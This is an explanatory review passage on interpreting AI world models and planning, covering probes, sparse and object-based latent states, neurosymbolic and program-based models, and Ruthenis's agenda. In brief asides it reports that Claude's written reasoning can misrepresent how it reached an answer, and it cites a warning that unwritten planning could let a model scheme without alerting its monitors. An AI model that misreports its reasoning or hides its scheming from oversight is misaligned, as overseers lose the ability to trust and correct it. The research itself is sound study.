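| Positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

For short time steps, an approximate formula for motion explains the difference:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Here r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which is proportional to the force on it. Two positions supply the first two terms, so the network only has to compute the acceleration. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did, and continue the curve. The ellipse method gave better long-range predictions, so choosing the network that predicts best would have meant choosing the one that represents force less precisely.

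This reply shows that a general-purpose network can represent gravitational force, but it doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues, who tested whether a network would apply the law to a new task. Liu and colleagues instead probed a network's activity for force. Their probes also worked because they already knew about forces and ellipses. Someone who had looked only for force in the network with 100 positions would have found it imperfectly represented and missed the concept the network represented best.

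### How far written reasoning helps

Current language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act, which can include an explicit plan. Researchers can read such a plan without a probe, and it can cover tasks far more complicated than a board game. Writing can also be part of the planning, because the model reads its earlier steps before writing the next one. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning that corrects mistakes in its written reasoning.

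The written plan can still leave out steps that affect the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin" without mentioning Texas, but features for Texas were active inside it. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento".

The text can also describe steps that didn't lead to the answer. A comment on Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* compares the planned rhymes with an example from mathematics, in which Claude chooses the result of a calculation first and then finds steps that lead to it. Someone reading those steps would see a valid calculation but be misled about how Claude got the number.

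Written reasoning is most informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it, because the model then has to write out the necessary steps. An inspector can test whether a model relies on its written steps by changing one and checking whether the later steps and actions change accordingly, much as researchers edited the Sokoban agent's plan. This test becomes more important as models get better at planning without writing, an ability that Hanna and Ameisen found grew with model size. They warn that it could let a model scheme without alerting people who monitor its output.

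### What board games give an inspector

In Sokoban and chess, researchers know the true state of the board and every possible move at each step. Bush and colleagues could therefore choose five labels per square before looking inside the network, and Jenner and colleagues could use puzzles that came with the correct continuation. Both networks stored information about a square in a predictable place. The Sokoban network was also small enough for researchers to examine every channel, whereas the approximate copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

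The chess network Leela shows how much network size matters. Chess has states and moves as clear as Sokoban's, but Leela has about 85 times as many parameters as the Sokoban network. Jenner's team found signs of look-ahead in Leela fairly easily but learned little about the algorithm behind them. They had first considered probing for future boards, but didn't know how the network would represent them if several futures were plausible.

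Researchers studying a rhyming couplet have some of the same advantages, because only a limited number of words fit at the end of the line. An agent repairing a large program is much harder to study. Its state includes thousands of files and any changes other people are making at the time, and its actions can be any text or command. Researchers could still record what the agent does and train probes to predict chosen actions, such as editing a test or deleting a file. These probes might give early warning of those actions, but not of a plan made up of other actions.

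## Designing world models that people can read

Developers can design an agent's world model to be easier to read, instead of relying on probes after it is built. Researchers usually support such designs by showing that a probe can find certain facts in the model, or that the agent plans well. They have rarely tested whether people can use the model to predict what the agent will do or work out why it failed.

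### A test with people

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with 70 people. They added a reverse world model to DreamerV3, which takes an action and its result and generates an image of the situation that would have come before. If a user wanted the agent to do something else, the image shows what the agent would have needed to see to do it.

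The researchers trained agents to make coffee in a small game world with strange recipes, some of which used lava. They then moved, blocked or removed an object so that the agents failed or wasted time. Participants watched a video of each attempt and had to identify the object and what had happened to it, from 16 possible combinations. Those who also saw the reverse model's images were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who saw only the video and some snapshots. The hardest case was a missing object that the recipe didn't need, which 27% identified with the images and 3% without.

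This is good evidence that a world model can help people diagnose a failure. But the researchers trained each agent on one unchanging layout so that a small change would confuse it. A robot's failures may have less obvious causes. The images also didn't make the latent state any easier to read. People who saw the images reported more trust in the agent, which would be harmful if the images were wrong, and the study didn't include misleading images.

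For the designs below, the evidence comes from probes, correlations and planning scores. That people would understand them better is still an assumption.

### Sparse latent states

A latent state is sparse if many of its numbers are exactly zero. In *LpWM*, Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) investigated whether sparsity makes a model's dynamics simpler. An extreme case shows why it might. If a model has one unit for each of eight rooms, an action such as "go east" can be a table that lists the next room for every room. The model then only has to multiply the state by a matrix to predict the next room.

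The same method works for continuous positions if the model divides them into small cells. For a state with d dimensions, each running from 0 to 1, Kuang and colleagues prove that N cells are enough to keep the error of a one-step prediction below

(√d / 2) · (L + 1) · N^(−1/d)

Here L is the largest factor by which the distance between two states can grow in one step. If L = 1 and the state has two dimensions, 10,000 cells guarantee an error of at most 0.014. With six dimensions, such as the joint angles of a robot arm, the same guarantee takes 27 trillion cells.

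LpWM is a practical compromise that modifies LeWorldModel, whose latent states contain almost no exact zeros. It sets negative numbers to zero and favours a distribution with many zeros. In the trained models, between 28% and 63% of the numbers were still nonzero, so even the sparsest state of 384 numbers had more than 100 nonzero values.

Kuang and colleagues tested LpWM on PushT, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position. They paired sparse and dense latent states with dynamics models of different complexity:

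| Dynamics model | Effect of sparsity on success rate |
|---|---|
| Linear, sees one past state | none (both versions fail) |
| Linear, sees three past states | +11 to 23 percentage points |
| Linear plus one nonlinear layer | +24 to 57 points |
| Same, with weights that depend on the state | +36 to 45 points |
| Transformer with one or six layers | about the same |

The largest gain came with a dynamics model that has 0.74 million parameters for a state of 384 numbers, compared with 25.8 million for the six-layer transformer. Sparsity therefore helped a much smaller dynamics model to plan, but didn't improve on the dense model when the dynamics model was large. Smaller models leave less for a person to inspect, and there are ways besides sparsity to save parameters. Schmidt and colleagues report that their world2vec models reproduce the true dynamics with at most a tenth as many parameters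 as DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 or LeWorldModel.

To find out what LpWM's numbers meant, Kuang and colleagues used a simulated room with four or nine zones, each pushing the agent in a different direction. A probe that received only the pattern of active and inactive numbers identified the zone with 94 to 99% accuracy. The sizes of the active numbers predicted the agent's exact position better than the pattern did. The pattern changed at the zone boundaries even when nothing on the screen marked them, so the model must have learned the zones from how the agent moved.

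The results were less clear for a robot arm that moves a cube. The researchers wanted to know whether the pattern of active numbers would change when the gripper touched the cube, so they measured how much it changed from one frame to the next. For example, if numbers 1 to 4 are active in one frame and 3 to 6 in the next, the two frames share two of six active numbers, an overlap of one third. The changes correlated strongly with the arm's motion (0.87) and hardly at all with contact (0.05). Adding a loss that penalises changes in the pattern raised the correlation with contact to 0.61 and lowered the correlation with the arm's motion to 0.40, without reducing planning success.

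So the pattern may mark a real change in the situation, but not the one an inspector cares about. Kuang and colleagues knew about the zones and the contact in advance, and could adjust the loss until the pattern matched them. In an unfamiliar environment, someone would still have to discover what each pattern stood for.

### A slot for each object

Object-based models divide the latent state into groups of numbers called slots, and ideally each slot describes one object. Someone who has found the slot for a cup could follow the cup through a rollout without searching the whole latent state, though the numbers inside the slot would still have no labels.

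Some of these models work well without labelled objects. *GOLeWM* (2026) describes one that learns its slots and dynamics together and had the highest average planning success on four benchmarks. On PushT, linear probes could read positions more accurately from its slots than from the other models compared. The design suits scenes with few objects. *World Models* (2026), a survey, calls object-based states more interpretable but says that the computation needed to model interactions grows with the number of pairs. Ten objects make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. The design also assumes that the scene divides cleanly into objects, which is doubtful for liquids such as spilled coffee.

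A slot may also fail to match an object. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an object encoder's slots separated the objects in PushT at several stages of the encoder's training. Better separation correlated with better planning (0.96), until the slots were good enough that further improvement hardly mattered. But planning with another encoder, which split objects between slots and mixed them with the background, still succeeded 75% of the time. Adding information about the agent's position and an extra training task raised this to 85%, the same as the well-separated slots achieved without those aids. Good planning is therefore weak evidence that each slot matches an object, so an inspector should check which parts of the image each slot covers.

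The evidence on performance is mixed. *Slot-MPC* (2026) reports that planning over slots was more efficient than planning over a single description of the whole scene, and solved long tasks that were difficult for other designs. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (2025) reports that policies performed worse with an object-based model than with DreamerV3. The researchers attribute this mainly to the slots' contents shifting when several objects interact. Such shifts would also make the model harder to inspect, because a probe trained on a cup standing alone might stop working when a robot's hand touches the cup.

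### Discrete states and named concepts

A discrete latent state consists of choices from a fixed list, like the tokens in IRIS. Discreteness needn't hurt performance. Kuang and colleagues mention that DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, did much better with discrete states than with continuous ones. But a person still can't tell what a token stands for by looking at it, and Zhang's probes worked about as well on DIAMOND, whose states are continuous, as on IRIS.

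In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) choose in advance what each number in the model's representation means. Their encoder looks at an image of a grid and rates, from 0 to 1, how true it is that each cell contains the agent, a wall, lava and so on. The developers write the rules of the dynamics model in logic, so it doesn't learn anything. For example, an agent that moves right will be in the next cell if there is no wall there. If the encoder gives 0.9 for the agent's current position and 0.1 for a wall in the next cell, the model gives the agent's presence in the next cell a rating of 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81.

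The encoder learns from a few yes-or-no labels for each recorded episode, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal, and from a loss that penalises breaking the rules, so nobody has to label individual cells. However, an encoder can satisfy this loss in unhelpful ways. For example, one rule is that if the agent tries to move right but stays in place, there must be a wall on its right. An encoder that never detects an agent can't break this rule, so the researchers had to block that solution during training.

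The trained encoder identified the concepts almost perfectly, and the exact rules kept long rollouts accurate. In Ice Slider, a puzzle in which the agent slides until it hits something, the model solved every level within the number of moves in the shortest solution. LeWorldModel solved 3.6% of levels under that limit and 69% with up to 20 moves. In another game, the researchers made a door open and close at every step. After they replaced their model's rules without retraining its encoder, it solved 95% of levels. LeWorldModel, which was also not retrained, solved 7%.

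These comparisons show how much exact rules help, since LeWorldModel had to learn the dynamics that the other model was given. A probe could recover the concepts just as well from LeWorldModel's encoding of a single image, and LeWorldModel's errors appeared only as it predicted further ahead.

The design needs complete rules, an environment without randomness, and images that show everything relevant. It resembles a chess program that has to recognise the pieces through a camera. Its labels also need testing, as Wentworth warned. When Andreoni and colleagues trained the encoder with another version of the logic, it failed to learn the concepts, even though its outputs had the same names.

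### Planning in visible images

Another approach is to make every intermediate state an image. Medeiros (2026), in *TACIT*, trained a network on a million pairs of maze images, one unsolved and the other with the solution drawn in red. If x₀ is the unsolved maze and x₁ the solved one, the network receives a blend of the two

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁

and learns to output the difference x₁ − x₀. To solve a new maze, it starts from x₀ and adds a tenth of its predicted difference ten times, which gives a series of images that anyone can look at.

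In a test with 50 smaller steps on 20 mazes, Medeiros detected none of the solution for the first 68% of the process. He detected 25% of it at t = 0.70 and more than 99% at t = 0.72. All parts of the path appeared together, at the same moment in every maze. He compares this to a flash of insight and concludes that the network doesn't trace the path from one end to the other.

The sudden appearance may come from how Medeiros detected the path. As a pixel changes steadily from white to red, its green and blue values fall from 1 to 0, and both are 0.3 when t is 0.7. In every maze, a test that counted a pixel as red only when those values fell below about 0.3 would find none of the path until t passed about 0.7, then all of it at once. Medeiros also describes a faint pink path in the first few images.

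The images probably reveal little about how the network finds the path. The training target is the same difference, x₁ − x₀, at every step, so a well-trained network has to compute the whole solution in its layers before the first image changes. Consistent with this, five steps produced almost as accurate a path as a hundred. TACIT also has no actions, so it can't show what would happen if someone turned left instead of right. Video generators that predict the result of each action are more useful to an inspector, but they too can show an outcome without explaining why the agent prefers it.

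### Ruthenis's argument for reading the world model

Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, makes a much larger claim in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*. He argues that if people could read and edit everything in an advanced AI's world model, they could align the AI even if its plans and values stayed hidden.

His reason is that people care about things in the world, whereas training usually rewards something easier to measure. In the example of the diamond in the vault, developers can only reward videos in which the diamond looks safe. If they could find the concept of the diamond's real location in the world model, they could use it to define the goal. They could then retrain the AI towards that goal, or keep only the world model and either train a new policy on it or write a search algorithm by hand.

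Ruthenis also argues that the world model is the easiest part of an agent to interpret. One reason is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which implies that many of the model's concepts would be familiar to people. The other is that the rest of the agent has to use the model. A planner may need any fact about the world, so the model has to store facts in a consistent format that the planner can use. Someone who worked out this format could read the whole model. A learned habit needs only consistent inputs and outputs, so its internal workings can be tangled and unlike those of any other habit.

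Ruthenis acknowledges that current language models don't fit this picture well. Researchers edited one so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then described the tower as being in Rome, but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. He suspects this is partly because researchers haven't yet recognised the unified model, and partly because such a model becomes useful only in more capable systems. The Sokoban network doesn't fit well either, because the same connections both predict how boxes move and extend the plan. Ruthenis is also less confident about reading an AI's simulations of possible futures than about reading its stored concepts, and anyone inspecting a planning agent needs to read both.

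One commenter objects that the post's argument leaves out motivation, because two agents with the same concepts can have very different purposes. Ruthenis agrees that knowing what a paperclip is doesn't make an agent want paperclips. He plans to use the concepts to build a new agent with a goal that people have chosen. This answers the objection when people can replace the policy, but anyone who has to judge an existing agent still needs to find out what it is trying to do.

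Other replies question whether a world model would contain the right concepts. It might contain several slightly different versions of a concept, and its training would affect which ones it kept. One commenter expects a world model to contain the concept of a chair but doubts that anything as abstract as human values would appear by default. Ruthenis thinks it would be easier to target a concept such as following an instruction the way the person who gave it intended.

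### Building a world model without an agent

In 2025 Ruthenis turned this argument into a project. *Research Agenda* proposes building a powerful world model, with no agent attached, in a symbolic language that people can learn to read. He hopes scientists could use it to solve alignment or to develop technologies that would help them solve it.

The method is to search for the shortest description of a large body of data, which would store each shared fact only once, at the highest level where it applies. Facts common to all trees would be stored under "tree", and the entry for each species would list only how it differs. Ruthenis wants to measure the description's length in a language people already know, such as Python. The description could introduce a better language, but it would have to define that language in Python, and he expects the shortest definition to consist of simple steps.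 A reader could start from the Python and learn one new term at a time. Using a neural network would make the description long, because it would have to list every parameter.

Ruthenis expects the shortest description to also be clear, but this needs a proof or an experiment. The lamp box is a reason for caution, since its smallest model, which has negative probabilities, was hard to read. It doesn't refute Ruthenis, because "smallest" there means the fewest states, not the shortest program.

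He divides the work into three problems:

- Learning an abstraction from examples, such as the concept of a cell from the behaviour of its molecules. He considers the theory well developed.
- Recognising a known abstraction when it appears in different data, as when the same tree falls on different parts of a camera image. He has a conceptual account but no formal one.
- Sorting raw data into sets of examples from which abstractions can be learned. He has only preliminary ideas.

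The problems depend on one another because learning an abstraction requires recognising several examples of it, and recognising them requires knowing the abstraction. In 2025, Ruthenis hoped to finish in three to five years. He has published arguments for the approach but no working system.

One commenter replied that the plan would require a revolution in program induction, the field that tries to infer programs from data, and that researchers there have used neural networks and hierarchical concepts for years. Ruthenis answered that he would use different tools, but he kept the details private because a powerful compressor could also help people build dangerous AI, so outsiders can't judge his answer. Another commenter argued that a good world model needs an agent, because there are endless facts to learn even about wrinkled shirts and only goals can determine which are worth learning.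 Ruthenis would let people make that choice by selecting the data.

Both discussions touched on how demanding it would be to keep a world model readable. Under the earlier post, a commenter suggested that a language model could write out its world model in words, equations and code. Ruthenis expected that keeping such a model readable would produce terabytes of connected text, and that consulting it would take far more computing power than would be available. At 250 words a minute, one terabyte of English would take more than 1,200 years to read. His 2025 agenda avoids running a language model at every step, but its output still has to be short enough for a person to read.

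A reply to the agenda cites Shane Legg's 2006 theorem that more powerful predictors must be more complex. Ruthenis accepts the theorem but points out that a complex model can still have clear parts. Wikipedia is far too large for anyone to hold in mind, yet people can find the article they need. Looking up the relevant part of a model works for a question such as how a certain door opens. It works less well for a question such as whether any combination of actions could injure someone, because the answer may depend on thousands of parts, even if each one is clear.

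### World models that people can audit

People may not need to read every part of a world model if a computer can check how the parts combine. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers prove that an AI system meets a safety specification. The proof would rely on a mathematical world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. If that model left out the person in the corridor, a proof that the delivery robot never hits anyone would be worthless. People therefore need to be able to audit the world model, even if a computer checks the proof.

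The most relevant progress since then has come from language models that write world models as programs. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) explains that the language model writes the code once and the computer then runs it, so people can inspect the program, replay its predictions and verify it separately. In one such system, a language model turns the written rules of a game into a Python program, which Monte Carlo tree search then uses to plan.

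*VisualPatchWorld* (2026) extends this to physical tasks whose rules nobody has written down. A language model proposes the form of each law, and an optimiser fits the constants to recorded data. This raised success from 12.8% to 92.3% on PushT and from 88.5% to 98.9% on Reacher. The paper also reports that earlier methods, run with three different language models, all produced programs in which the tip of a two-part arm moved like a free point, regardless of the joints. An auditor who knows how arms work can see this mistake in the code, whereas in a latent state it might show up only as a prediction error.

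Writing, repairing and running programs repeatedly can take a lot of computation, according to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). A readable program can also pass its tests and still be inadequate. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) shows that a model can predict random games accurately without being good enough for playing well. For example, a chess model without castling would be right about nearly every move in random games but would misjudge many positions in serious play. An auditor who knows the rules of chess can check the code for castling, but nobody has a complete list of rules for checking a program that models a building full of people.

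### Choosing a design

The choice depends mainly on whether anyone can write down the environment's rules:

| Design | Suitable environment | Question it helps answer | Loss of performance to expect | Evidence that people can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts with given rules | fully visible, no randomness, all rules known | Which facts will be true after each action? | none in the grid games tested | concepts matched the true state; no test with people |
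| Program written by a language model | games and simple physical systems | Which rule led to this prediction? | small in some tasks, serious if a rare rule is missing | anyone who reads code can inspect it; benefit assumed |
| Object slots | a few separate objects | Which object will move, and where? | varies from a gain to a clear loss | probes find positions; benefit assumed |
| Sparse latent state | movement with distinct phases, such as contact | Has the situation changed in kind? | none on PushT, and a gain with medium-sized dynamics models | patterns matched known phases; benefit assumed |
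| Ordinary latent state with a decoder or reverse model | camera images, rules unknown | What did the agent expect to see? | little from a decoder in the games tested | reverse-model images helped people explain failures |
| Solution drawn in images (TACIT) | small visual puzzles | What answer is the network producing? | unknown | images are visible, but the reasoning isn't |
| Standalone symbolic model (Ruthenis) | any, in principle | How does this part of the world work? | unknown, possibly very large | no working system to test |
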